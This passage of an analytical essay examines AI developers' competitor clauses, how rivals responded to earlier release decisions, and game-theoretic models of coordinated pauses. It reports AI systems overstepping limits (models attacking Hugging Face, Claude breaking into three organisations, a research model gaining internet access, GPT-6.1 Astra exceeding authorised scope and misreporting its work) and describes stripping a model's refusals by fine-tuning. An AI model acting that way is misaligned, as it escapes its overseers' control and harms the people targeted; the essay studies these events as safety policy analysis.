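Other parts of the policy could stop this. DeepSeek records both a model's marginal and cumulative contributions to risk, which could reveal risk creep. It also says it won't release a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable. If it applies these rules firmly at every level, a rival's release would reduce scrutiny without deciding the outcome. But DeepSeek bases its red lines mainly on expert judgement and an emerging international discussion, as the Bulgarian article *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* reports. The ethics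 committee that approves L2 releases consists of people from the company's own management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams.

Even so, the policy calls for much more than DeepSeek reported for its release a year earlier. It is also one of the few policies that state a condition under which a company committed to open weights would keep them private. DeepSeek has also arranged some outside checking. 程 notes that the safety organisation 安远AI published an independent assessment of DeepSeek's V4-Pro model in November.

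### When a rival's safeguards are unknown

Developers often can't tell how safe a rival's model is. In that case, OpenAI's safeguards stay in place, because its policy requires it to confirm that a rival lacks comparable safeguards before lowering its own. Anthropic, however, is free to go ahead, because its promises to delay apply only when it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors.

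Anthropic concedes that it often won't know enough to determine whether one of its scenarios applies, and says it will then use its best judgement. Such information is scarce. The Bulgarian article cites an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models from nine leading Chinese AI companies. Safety test results had been published for only 3.6% of the models, or about 31.

DeepSeek's levels require less knowledge of this kind because they depend on what rival models can do, not on how well their developers protect them. This makes the policy easier to apply, but the levels don't distinguish between a rival that keeps a dangerous ability behind strong safeguards and one that sells it to anyone.

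Requiring certainty about rivals before any response would also have drawbacks. A developer might keep a burdensome safeguard for months after it stopped making a difference, because it couldn't prove that attackers had switched to a rival's model. OpenAI accepts that drawback by demanding rigorous confirmation. Anthropic seems more concerned about the opposite error, stopping while less careful companies continue. Which error is worse depends on the danger. When each new model adds to a risk, such as loss of control, going ahead by mistake does harm whatever rivals have done, so the stricter default is easier to justify.

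### Has any developer used its clause?

No developer appears to have publicly lowered its safeguards under a competitor clause. As late as July 2026, Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had not arisen. OpenAI would have to announce any such adjustment, and its November 2026 statement describes stronger safeguards, including more monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that the company had also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

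OpenAI said that this pause hurt its competitive position. The same concern underlies the competitor clauses, but here OpenAI used it to call for common standards, so that companies that take longer over safety would not lose out to faster ones. Anthropic's delay in November also went beyond what it had specifically promised. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the company wanted to "hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". According to Business Standard, Amodei stressed that the delay was proactive and that no security incident had prompted it. No one could have predicted either decision from the two companies' competitor clauses alone.

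The lack of announcements is weaker evidence that rivals' releases have had no effect. OpenAI can consider other companies' deployments in an ordinary decision about safeguards. A developer whose thresholds include a comparison may never need an exception. A company can also change the policy itself. In February 2026, Anthropic removed the promise to which its old clause was an exception, so it did not have to invoke the clause.

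Outsiders can detect some of these changes. Anthropic promises to publish each new version of its policy by the date it takes effect and to record the differences in a changelog. But the changelog entry for October 2024, when the footnote about lowering safeguards first appeared, lists eleven notable changes and doesn't mention the footnote. Readers who relied on that entry would have missed it, though they could have found it by comparing the two versions.

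Changes to definitions are harder to interpret. In February 2026, Anthropic's working test for a highly capable model was whether it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. By July, the test required progress to be twice as fast as Anthropic would otherwise expect, and twice as fast as the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much to the research. A steady pace would not count, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI, because Anthropic reasons that steady progress may continue without accelerating. The same definition determines when Anthropic's promises to delay apply, but the changelog records the change only under the threshold for automated research, so readers studying the company's response to its rivals have to make that connection themselves.

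## What did rivals do after earlier first moves?

No developer has openly used a competitor clause, so the best evidence of how developers respond to a rival's first move is what they did after earlier ones. In each of five cases since 2019, a developer took a step others had held back from, and at least one other then moved too.

A follower that took the first release as evidence of safety would likely have cited the first developer's tests or record. One that relied on the "already out there" argument would likely have compared its system with what people could already get. A follower under competitive pressure would likely have moved when it started to lose customers or a technical lead. The follower may also have been about to take the step anyway.

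### GPT-2 and its copies

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, and published only the smallest of its four versions. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that OpenAI feared people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others by email and automate abuse on social media. OpenAI released the versions in order of size, from 124 million parameters in February to 1.5 billion in November.

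But OpenAI had described how GPT-2 worked, and others soon replicated it. Students at Brown University published a similar model in August, partly to show that replication was possible. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, also replicated GPT-2 and wrote that he would publish his version, but changed his mind after talking to researchers. The Brown students and Leahy reached opposite decisions, although neither had a product to sell and both knew what OpenAI had said about the danger.

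Organisations with their own models split in the same way. Salesforce published a language model called CTRL, along with an analysis of its likely social effects. Hugging Face kept some of its models private, and the researchers behind a model called GROVER released it in stages, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. AI21 noted that its text-generation demo used a model no bigger than the public versions of GPT-2 and GROVER. This is an early example of a developer comparing its model with a baseline that changes as other developers release theirs.

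OpenAI released the full model partly because it had seen little misuse. On the public forums it monitored, people discussed misuse but almost nobody acted on it. Solaiman and colleagues accept that this does not rule out misuse by states or sophisticated criminals, who are harder to observe. The evidence also came mostly from the smaller versions, since a full-size copy had been public for only about ten weeks.

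Another reason for releasing the full GPT-2 model was a form of the "already out there" argument. OpenAI had already described the model and released smaller versions, so motivated people could replicate it whether or not OpenAI published it, as the Brown students had shown. But OpenAI had made that replication possible, and the finished model was useful to many people who could not have built one. Research partners at Cornell University had also found diminishing returns to size when they studied whether people could detect the model's text, which made releasing the full model look like a small step. That comparison used OpenAI's own earlier releases as the baseline, which can lead to risk creep.

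Competitive pressure explains little here. OpenAI sold no language model in 2019, and it had already released three of the four sizes when the Brown copy appeared. It might well have released the fourth on the same schedule without the copy.

### Image generators in 2022

OpenAI introduced the image generator DALL·E 2 in April 2022 behind a waiting list. In May, Google described a rival system, Imagen, but withheld it because of possible misuse and the stereotypes and offensive material in its training data. Unlike OpenAI and Google, the much smaller Stability AI released the weights of its model, Stable Diffusion, in August. It had planned to start with a version on its own servers and publish the weights later. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version opened.

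OpenAI dropped DALL·E 2's waiting list on 28 September, about five weeks after Stable Diffusion's public release. It said that stronger filters and lessons from early users had made this possible. The timing is consistent with competitive pressure, but OpenAI had started inviting a million people from the waiting list in July, a month before Stable Diffusion came out. Google moved more slowly and offered a tightly limited demonstration of Imagen in November.

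Both companies let more people use their systems but, unlike Stability AI, kept the weights private and the filters on, even though anyone with a good graphics card could by then make unfiltered pictures with Stable Diffusion. If they had acted on the "already out there" argument, they could have dropped the filters too. They had other reasons to keep them, such as their reputations and legal exposure, which applied whether or not the filters lowered the total harm in the world.

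### Google after ChatGPT

Google announced its conversational model, LaMDA, in May 2021, before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. But it let the public try only restricted versions. In December 2022, after ChatGPT had become very popular, Google executives reportedly told staff that the company had to be more cautious than a start-up, because people rely on Google's answers and chatbots make things up.

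In January 2023 the New York Times reported on an internal presentation in which Google said it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take when releasing AI technology. Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February and opened it to the public in the United States and Britain on 21 March, 68 and 111 days after ChatGPT's release.

The reported wording is about how much risk Google would accept, not how much risk it thought there was. In the formula from Choi and his co-authors, a firm that would lose nine times its profit from an unsafe product releases only if the probability of danger is below 10%. Suppose that waiting now costs the firm half that profit, because customers leave for a rival. The threshold then rises to (1 + 0.5)/(1 + 9), or 15%. If the firm puts the probability between 10% and 15%, releasing the product is now in its own interest, though a month earlier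 it would have held the product back, even if it has learned nothing new about it.

The first two months of ChatGPT's use showed Google that the public would put up with a chatbot that often made mistakes, which was directly relevant to Google's worry about its reputation. But a start-up's experience didn't reliably predict how people would treat Google. After an advertisement for Google's chatbot, Bard, was found to contain a factual error, Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

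Competitive pressure is the best explanation for the speed of Google's response. Google already had the technology, so it did not have to copy the capability. It would probably have released a chatbot eventually, but nothing in its earlier behaviour suggests it would have done so by March 2023.

### Open weights, from Llama to DeepSeek

Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within about two weeks someone had posted them online. In July, Meta published the weights of Llama 2 for almost anyone to use, including businesses. As with Stability AI, an outsider took the first irreversible step by making public what the company had released only to a limited group.

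OpenAI did not follow. It had not published the weights of a language model since GPT-2, and it published none for two more years. Then, in January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that rivalled OpenAI's best public reasoning model on many tests. Eleven days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, answered a question on Reddit about releasing weights. He said he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history", but that not everyone at the company agreed and that a new approach was not its highest priority (reproduced in Willison, 2025).

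OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August 2025, a little over six months after R1. It explained the release that day in *Open weights and AI for all* (2025), which presents the models as a way to spread access to AI and to help allied countries build on democratic values. In remarks to CNBC reported by NDTV, Altman said more bluntly that if OpenAI hadn't acted, the world would have been built mostly on Chinese open-source models. He said this "loomed large" in the decision but wasn't the only factor.

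Industry insiders who spoke to Fortune (2025) saw more ordinary commercial motives. They said that business customers wanted models they could inspect and adapt, and that OpenAI found it harder to justify a fully closed approach as its lead shrank. By their account, DeepSeek was the immediate trigger, but demand for open models was already growing.

The timing helps to separate the explanations. If OpenAI had needed only the "already out there" argument, it could have published a model about as capable as Llama 2 in 2023, which would have added very little risk. It didn't, and it acted on the argument only once an open-weight rival had come close to the products OpenAI sold. The argument removes an objection to releasing a model, but a developer still needs a reason to release one.

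OpenAI also copied DeepSeek only in part. DeepSeek had published its strongest model, whereas gpt-oss was weaker than o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI had been selling since April. GPT-5 came out later in the same week as gpt-oss (Gordon, 2025, *OpenAI's open-source pivot shows how U.S. tech is trying to catch up*). OpenAI therefore gave away a model that was about to fall further behind its best product, which did little harm to its sales.

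### Attacking its own model

Before the release, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous gpt-oss could become if an attacker had it. Developers of open models had usually reported how often the model refused dangerous requests. Refusal rates reveal little about the risk of an open-weight model, because an attacker can train the refusals away. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore attacked the larger gpt-oss model themselves.

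They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They first used reinforcement learning, which rewards chosen behaviour, to train the model to comply with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general ability.

Then they trained it to be as capable as possible in two dangerous areas. For biology, they taught it to search the web while reasoning and gave it material on pathogens, laboratory techniques and mistakes in experimental procedures. For hacking, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into a system to find hidden text. They called this malicious fine-tuning and kept the resulting models private.

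These tests could show whether a malicious user could push gpt-oss to the High level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which is a question of absolute risk. In biology, High means that a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The tests could also show whether gpt-oss would advance what open models could already do, which is a question of marginal risk. OpenAI's policy did not make the marginal risk question a condition of release, but Wallace and colleagues say they gave it more weight than in earlier releases because a developer can do little about an open model once it is out.

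### How gpt-oss compared with models already available

The biology comparison included a version of o3 without refusals and three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528 (a May 2025 update of R1), Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking. The table gives the results for the maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss.

| Test | Human expert standard | Compared with open rivals | Compared with o3 |
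|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-to-find laboratory knowledge, multiple choice | 80%, not reached | About level with Kimi K2 | One point higher |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 54%, not reached | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 | Lower |
| Long answers about creating biological threats | 20%, exceeded | Within the margin of error of all three | Lower |
| Fixing errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4%, not reached | Clearly above all three | Lower |
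| Four outside tests by SecureBio | Not a single standard | About 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 | About level |

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran the last group of tests with OpenAI. The 3-to-5-point lead is an average over the four tests, measured against a version of the DeepSeek model that could also search the web.

These results support a limited version of the "already out there" argument. On most tests, at least one existing open model came close to gpt-oss. But on unpublished laboratory procedures, both the fine-tuned model and the original did significantly better than the open rivals, and a novice would need this kind of practical troubleshooting help. Wallace and colleagues therefore conclude that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier.

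The hacking results allowed no such comparison, because o3 was the only other model tested. On professional-level challenges, the fine-tuned model scored three percentage points below o3. None of the models completed any of five simulated network attacks unaided. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve three-quarters of the professional-level set. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching code offline but would probably reveal an attacker on a live system. OpenAI's case for release in this area therefore rested on the model's low absolute capability, not on what rivals had already published.

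### Was it a fair comparison?

OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to be dangerous but did not do the same to rival models. It also tested most of the rival models without web search. Both choices made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to the others than it was. If the same treatment had raised DeepSeek's average by four points, for example, most or all of gpt-oss's lead in the SecureBio tests would have disappeared.

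That makes the finding of low marginal risk from gpt-oss more convincing, but it also means that nobody had measured how dangerous the existing open models could become. An attacker could have fine-tuned Kimi K2, for example, just as OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss.

Test scores also don't measure how easy a model is to run, as Wallace and colleagues acknowledge. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that the larger model fits on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory and that the smaller one needs only 16 gigabytes. DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion parameters and, as published, takes up about ten times as much memory as the larger gpt-oss model. Users can compress it with some loss of quality, but some attackers who could run gpt-oss may still not have been able to switch to DeepSeek's model.

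The baseline also changed during the assessment. At first, OpenAI compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking then came out in July 2025. SecureBio had already finished its work, so OpenAI compared gpt-oss with these two models itself. OpenAI says this comparison confirmed that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art.

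OpenAI postponed the release of gpt-oss in July, saying it needed more time for safety tests, and rivals raised the baseline during the delay. If OpenAI had released the same model a month earlier, it would have looked more like a step forward. The model became no safer in those weeks, but its release became easier to justify against a baseline that included AI models already available.

Wallace and colleagues recognized the danger of risk creep and warn developers of open models to consider absolute as well as marginal risk. The gpt-oss models themselves became part of the baseline for whoever released next.

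### What outsiders could check

METR, one of the outside reviewers, had a narrow task (METR, 2025). OpenAI asked for recommendations on testing that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not judge the model's overall capabilities or whether its weights should be released, and a non-disclosure agreement gave OpenAI the right to approve what METR published. METR made 17 recommendations and counted eight as implemented, including five of the six it considered most urgent. OpenAI says it acted on 11 of the 22 recommendations from all its outside reviewers.

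METR considered the recommendation about the High threshold only partly addressed. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it didn't share them or the reasoning behind them. This matters because o3 was already close to the High threshold. It had beaten human experts on three of four biology tests, all except the one on finding errors in published procedures. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that fine-tuned gpt-oss was below High, but outsiders could not check how far below, or whether a slightly better result on one test would have changed that conclusion.

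The threat model also left out better-resourced actors who might make gpt-oss more dangerous by accident. METR notes that OpenAI did not ask it to consider them. For example, a biology company could retrain gpt-oss extensively for legitimate research and publish the result, which a malicious user could then build on.

### What part the comparison played

Wallace and colleagues write that their findings "contributed to our decision" to release gpt-oss. The order of events suggests that the findings served as a check on a plan OpenAI already had. Altman had spoken in favour of a new open-source strategy in January, and OpenAI had announced in March that an open-weight model was coming. In the model card, OpenAI says it investigated the marginal-risk question "given our plan to release gpt-oss as open weights".

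A check can still affect a release decision. If malicious fine-tuning had produced a model at the High level, OpenAI's own policy would have required safeguards that an open-weight release can hardly provide. The delay in July suggests that safety testing had some effect on the schedule. It is harder to know what OpenAI would have done if gpt-oss had stayed below High but been far ahead of every other open model, because no such case arose.

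Competitive pressure therefore best explains why OpenAI wanted to release an open model, and the "already out there" argument helps explain why it thought it could. There is no sign that OpenAI took DeepSeek's release as evidence of safety. The paper compares the models' capabilities and never argues that DeepSeek's models were harmless because months had passed without a disaster.

Anthropic did not publish the weights of any Claude model in 2025, although Goldman (2025) noted in *DeepSeek just flipped the AI script in favor of open-source* that DeepSeek's release put pressure on it too. Anthropic could have run the same comparison with the same Chinese models, and a weak enough version of Claude would have passed. An open rival near the frontier was therefore not enough to make every closed developer publish its weights, even when all of them could use the marginal-risk argument.

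### After Claude Mythos

In the fifth case, the first move was to restrict access to a model. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which had exceptional hacking ability. It gave access only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software. A rival could respond by building a comparable model, by restricting access to one in the same way, or both.

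OpenAI did both. It announced a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for security work, in May and opened the full version to verified defenders on 22 June. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reports that the model scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of work with software vulnerabilities, against 83.8% for Anthropic's newer Mythos 5. OpenAI's ordinary GPT-5.5 scored only slightly less, at 81.8%. The gap between the two OpenAI models was much wider on ExploitGym, which tests the ability to exploit flaws. The specialised version scored 39.5% and the ordinary one about 26%.

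OpenAI could hardly have developed the underlying ability in response to Mythos, because it had a preview ready about a month after Anthropic's announcement, built on a model it had just released. Mythos may still have influenced how OpenAI packaged and sold the ability.

The copied restriction has several possible causes. One is OpenAI's own policy, which had required safeguards for highly capable models since April 2025, a year before Mythos. Another is the US government, which asked OpenAI to limit its preview of the more capable GPT-5.6 to trusted partners, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*. The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5 and a related model, Fable 5. Two companies that restrict their models at the same government's request may look as if one is copying the other.

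That restriction was also short, as OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, about two weeks after announcing its work with the government. Britain's AI Security Institute had found ways around the model's cybersecurity safeguards within hours, and OpenAI said it had fixed these weaknesses before the release. In August OpenAI added GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version with fewer restrictions for vetted defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) mentions a commercial reason for this, since many defenders had complained that frontier models refused too much of their legitimate work.

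OpenAI gave its reason in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), named after its programme for security customers. OpenAI argues that dangerous capabilities are spreading and that trusted defenders should have them before attackers use them at scale. This is a version of the "already out there" argument, but about a capability that will be out there soon. It justifies giving defenders access but not releasing the model to everyone. The argument depends on how quickly defenders can fix the flaws they find and how well OpenAI chooses the defenders.

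The choice gets harder as the number of approved customers grows. If each had a 0.5% chance of letting the wrong people use the model, the chance of at least one such leak would be about 10% with 20 customers and 92% with 500. OpenAI could reduce the risk by monitoring use and cutting off customers, since it keeps the weights.

By November 2026, OpenAI was ready to release GPT-6 Cyber, which it rated Critical for cybersecurity, one level above GPT-5.6-Cyber. The Indian Express reports that the model had helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. OpenAI gave it first to selected customers in its most permissive access tier, Daybreak Red, and planned to extend it within weeks to everyone approved for that tier. On the same day, it opened GPT-5.6-Cyber to all Daybreak Red customers.

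So access stayed restricted, but each model went first to a small group and then to a larger one as a stronger model replaced it. This is less risky than publishing the weights, and the older models may well be less dangerous once defenders have used them to fix the flaws those models can find. But a customer group that was too large for the newest model in November could be acceptable by December without any new evidence of safety.

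Other rivals copied less of the restriction. In the week of GPT-5.6's public release, SpaceXAI launched Grok 4.5 and Meta launched Muse Spark 1.1, which the Center for AI Safety judges to be months behind the frontier. Moonshot AI soon narrowed the gap further with Kimi K3. These releases show that a leader's restriction covers only its own models, and that followers can approach the same capability through a series of ordinary releases. The models were weaker than the ones Anthropic and OpenAI had restricted, so the releases don't show that these developers would have released a Mythos-level model to everyone.

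### How strong is the evidence for each reason?

In the table, "strong" means that the follower gave the reason at the time or that reports of internal documents support it. "Moderate" means that the timing fits and some evidence supports the reason, and "weak" means only that the reason is possible. The last column gives the likelihood that the follower would have taken about the same step at about the same time without the first move.

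| Follower's step | Rival's release as evidence of safety | "Already out there" | Competitive pressure | Would it have happened anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI releases the full GPT-2, 2019 | Weak: the quiet record came mainly from its own smaller models | Strong: it said others could replicate the model | Weak: it had no product to protect | Likely |
| OpenAI ends the DALL·E 2 waiting list, 2022 | Weak | Weak: it kept its filters and its weights | Moderate: it moved within five weeks | Likely |
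| Google releases Bard, 2023 | Weak: ChatGPT showed that users would tolerate errors | Weak | Strong: it reportedly decided to accept more risk | Unlikely so soon |
| OpenAI releases gpt-oss, 2025 | None found | Strong: it measured and published the comparison | Strong: Altman named Chinese open models as a major factor | Possible, but probably later |
| OpenAI offers restricted cyber models, 2026 | None found | Moderate: it said the capabilities were spreading | Moderate: it was competing for security customers | Likely for the capability, uncertain for the restriction |

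## Can one developer's restraint spread in the same way?

In the basic cascade model, restraint spreads just as release does. But this assumes that rivals see a decision to hold back as clearly as a release, and that a developer loses no more by holding back than by following.

Neither is true of AI. When a developer announces a release, customers can try the product within minutes, but a developer that decides against a release often has no reason to say so. In November 2026, TRT Haber, relaying a report by Axios, wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic both had far more advanced models than those on sale and were struggling to control them. According to Axios's sources, people at the companies and in the research community had raised the options of keeping future models for internal use or ending the training of new ones. If a company kept a model for internal use, rivals would see only that it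 had released nothing. The company could also use that model to build the next one, so even a confirmed decision not to release wouldn't show that it had slowed down.

One developer can also end a pause that all the others are keeping. If six developers are holding back and each has a 5% chance of giving up in any month, the chance that all six are still holding back after half a year is 0.95³⁶, or about 16%. A single developer that holds back can't reverse a release in the same way, because its refusal doesn't take anyone else's product off the market. Breaking the pause does the most damage when attackers need only one unguarded model, and less when each model adds its own risk, as with loss of control.

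Holding back also costs most when nobody else does it. Suppose there are five developers, and any that pauses loses 2% of its annual profit for every rival that carries on. The first to pause would lose 8%, the second 6% and the third 4%. If each is willing to give up at most 5% for safety, none will go first. But if two paused anyway, the third would join, then the fourth and the fifth, and by then none would be losing anything. Restraint can therefore spread, but someone has to start it at a loss, whereas the first developer to release usually gains customers.

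### Two firms that would both rather stop

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He said he thought so. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable deal would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange and models why two firms that both want to stop might still continue.

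In their model, each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm keeps developing, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Stopping is permanent, and once both firms have stopped, the risk disappears and they keep earning from what they have built. The firms know how large the risk is, so neither learns anything about safety from the other, and one firm's decision to stop can lead its rival to stop only by changing what the rival expects to gain.

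If each firm sees at once when the other stops, the race ends in time. At some point, further development isn't worth the risk even for a firm whose rival has stopped. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop for the same reason. But if the news travels slowly, the first firm to stop loses ground to a rival that is still racing, while the danger continues. If the delay is long enough, both firms may race until disaster strikes, because neither gains by stopping alone.

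A firm may also suspect that its rival would never stop. Fudenberg and Koh call the chance that a rival is not of this type its perceived rationality. In their numerical example, profits grow at a rate of 50% per period with a firm's own progress and shrink at 25% with its rival's, the firms discount the future at 10%, and disaster comes after one period on average if development continues. If news of a stop takes two periods to arrive on average, their formulas give these values, in multiples of one period's current profit:

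| What happens | Value to the firm |
|---|---|
| Both firms stop now | 10 |
| The rival stops now, and the firm stops when it hears | 5.5 |
| The firm stops now, and the rival stops when it hears | 3.2 |
| Neither ever stops | 1.2 |
| The firm stops now, and the rival never does | 0.7 |

Suppose a firm expects its rival, if rational, to stop today. If the firm also stops today instead of waiting to see what the rival does, it gains about 4.5 if the rival stops and loses about 0.4 if the rival never does. Stopping today is worthwhile if the chance that the rival is rational is above 8.7%. If the firm has to stop first and hope the rival follows, it gains only about 2.1 if the rival follows and still loses about 0.4 if the rival never does, so the chance has to be above 17.4%.

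This produces three zones:

- **Low (below 8.7%):** Neither firm ever stops, and disaster is certain.
- **Intermediate (8.7% to 17.4%):** Two rational firms may both stop at once or both race forever. Either outcome is stable, because neither firm gains by changing course alone.
- **High (above 17.4%):** Stopping first is now worthwhile against a rival that would otherwise race on, which limits how often two rational firms can race forever. If each thinks the other is 50% likely to be rational, the chance is at most 4.4%.

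Faster news helps a firm that stops first, because a rational rival follows sooner. But it undermines a plan for both firms to stop on the same day, because each can keep racing, check whether the other stopped as agreed, and lose little by waiting.

| Average time until a rival hears of a stop | Perceived rationality needed to stop together | Perceived rationality needed to stop first |
|---|---|---|
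| 4 periods | 6.9% | 30% |
| 2 periods | 8.7% | 17% |
| 1 period | 12% | 11% |
| Half a period | 18% | 7.9% |

Two firms that each think the other is 8.3% likely to be rational could stop together if news of each other's actions took four periods to arrive. If it took one or two periods, they would race to disaster, and if it took half a period, a firm would gain by stopping first. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore make a pause less likely, and a large one could make it possible again.

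The percentages are low because disaster in this example is so close that even a small chance of a safe stop is worth a lot. They don't measure the trust that real developers need. In the main model, risk also depends only on the most advanced technology, so a firm that stops alone doesn't reduce it. That is too pessimistic for dangers that add up across AI models. Real pauses have lasted weeks. A developer that can restart loses less if its rival carries on, but its rival also has less reason to treat the pause as a commitment. Fudenberg and Koh leave restarting to future work.

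### Spreading through recruits

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes another way caution can spread, a "Race to the Top". Amodei writes that many candidates join Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices. He asks those who accept to tell the companies they turned down why, and says that once a few have done so, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media can have a similar effect. If he is right, the first developer to adopt a cautious practice benefits from doing so, which makes it easier to start a chain.

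The evidence for this is Amodei's own account, and he doesn't say which companies changed what. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but points out that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise a practice they don't much care about. Rivals would then overestimate how much it matters to recruits. This resembles a cascade because companies would be copying a practice based on statements that carry little information, though here the mistake would usually favour caution. thezvi's more serious objection is that Anthropic also races to stay at the front, which makes others race. Amodei partly concedes this, saying that a leading company can do more to raise others' standards but that being ahead also speeds up the field.

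### July to September 2026

Several developers held back in 2026, but the cause is often hard to identify because they had similar accidents at about the same time. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Nine days later, after a review of 141,000 evaluation runs, Anthropic announced that Claude had broken into three organisations, according to KTVU. In August OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement-learning work, and Anthropic said at the end of the month that it had paused some of its riskier training. Anthropic may have been following OpenAI, but each company's own incidents would have given it reason to pause even if the other had not.

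OpenAI was also calling for a slower race before Amodei did, as *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reported on 9 September. A few days later, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that companies admit outside evaluators with access like an employee's, that companies and governments in democratic countries agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that the United States seek coordination with authoritarian states. Amodei's reasons were that AI was speeding up its own development and that the Hugging Face attack might have been catastrophic with more capable agents. He wrote that every frontier company should act as if the attack had happened to it. He was therefore reacting to a rival's accident, not copying a rival's restraint. In the cascade model, the attack resembles a published "dangerous" result, which everyone can use no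 matter who ran the test.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own and left the rest for others to join. Mills (2026), in *Slowing AI Development Backed by OpenAI After 2026 Breach*, reported on 13 September that Sam Altman was open to slowing down with other leading developers. Altman also pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. This is the clearest case of one developer copying another's caution in 2026, because OpenAI took up a specific measure just after a rival announced it. The measure was also easy to copy, because admitting evaluators doesn't by itself delay a product.

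Governments soon gave other companies a reason to do the same. In late September several leading developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that, according to Amodei's second essay, advocated similar steps across the industry. A company that admitted evaluators after that could have been following the example of Anthropic or OpenAI, or responding to the White House.

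Evaluators could tell rivals sooner whether a company has really stopped, and Amodei calls them the key to verifying any promise about pace. In the *Racing to Ruin* model, faster news helps a company that goes first but makes a simultaneous pause harder to sustain. Evaluators would therefore fit Anthropic's approach of acting first better than a plan for everyone to stop on the same day. They might also raise each company's trust in the others, which would help both approaches.

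### A model held back, then replaced

OpenAI's other two steps in September followed from problems with its own models. It paused training after a research model gained internet access, and on 28 September it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model wasn't good enough at keeping to what users had authorised or at telling them what kind of work it had done. Here OpenAI acted on its private signal, as a developer outside a cascade would, and nothing suggests that it was copying anyone.

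The restraint didn't last long. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after it had halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 and two days before Anthropic's stock market debut. Bloomberg (2026) reports that OpenAI had by then resumed training, with the models cut off from the internet. OpenAI also advertised that the new model had beaten Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost. Anthropic had kept releasing models as well, including updates to Mythos and Fable, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. So the two companies kept competing for more than two months after both had agreed in public that AI should slow down.

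The September delay may still have been useful. OpenAI could have used the time to fix the fault, in which case an early release of the next model would be a good result. But rivals saw a leading developer hold back a model and then launch a better one within eight weeks, which gave them little reason to expect that OpenAI would wait if they paused.

### The two statements of 30 November

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the start of its next model's initial training by six weeks, from November to January, and would wait longer if safety and security weren't good enough by then. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that smaller research projects continued and that the company was moving more than 100 employees to safety and related work, on top of several dozen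 it had already moved.

Anthropic will also try out a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it won't use the model for research meant to make future models more capable, though it may use it for safety work. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. He calls the shorter wait a first step, and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he presents Anthropic's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. The gap is what one would expect if a company loses more by holding back alone than when its rivals must wait too.

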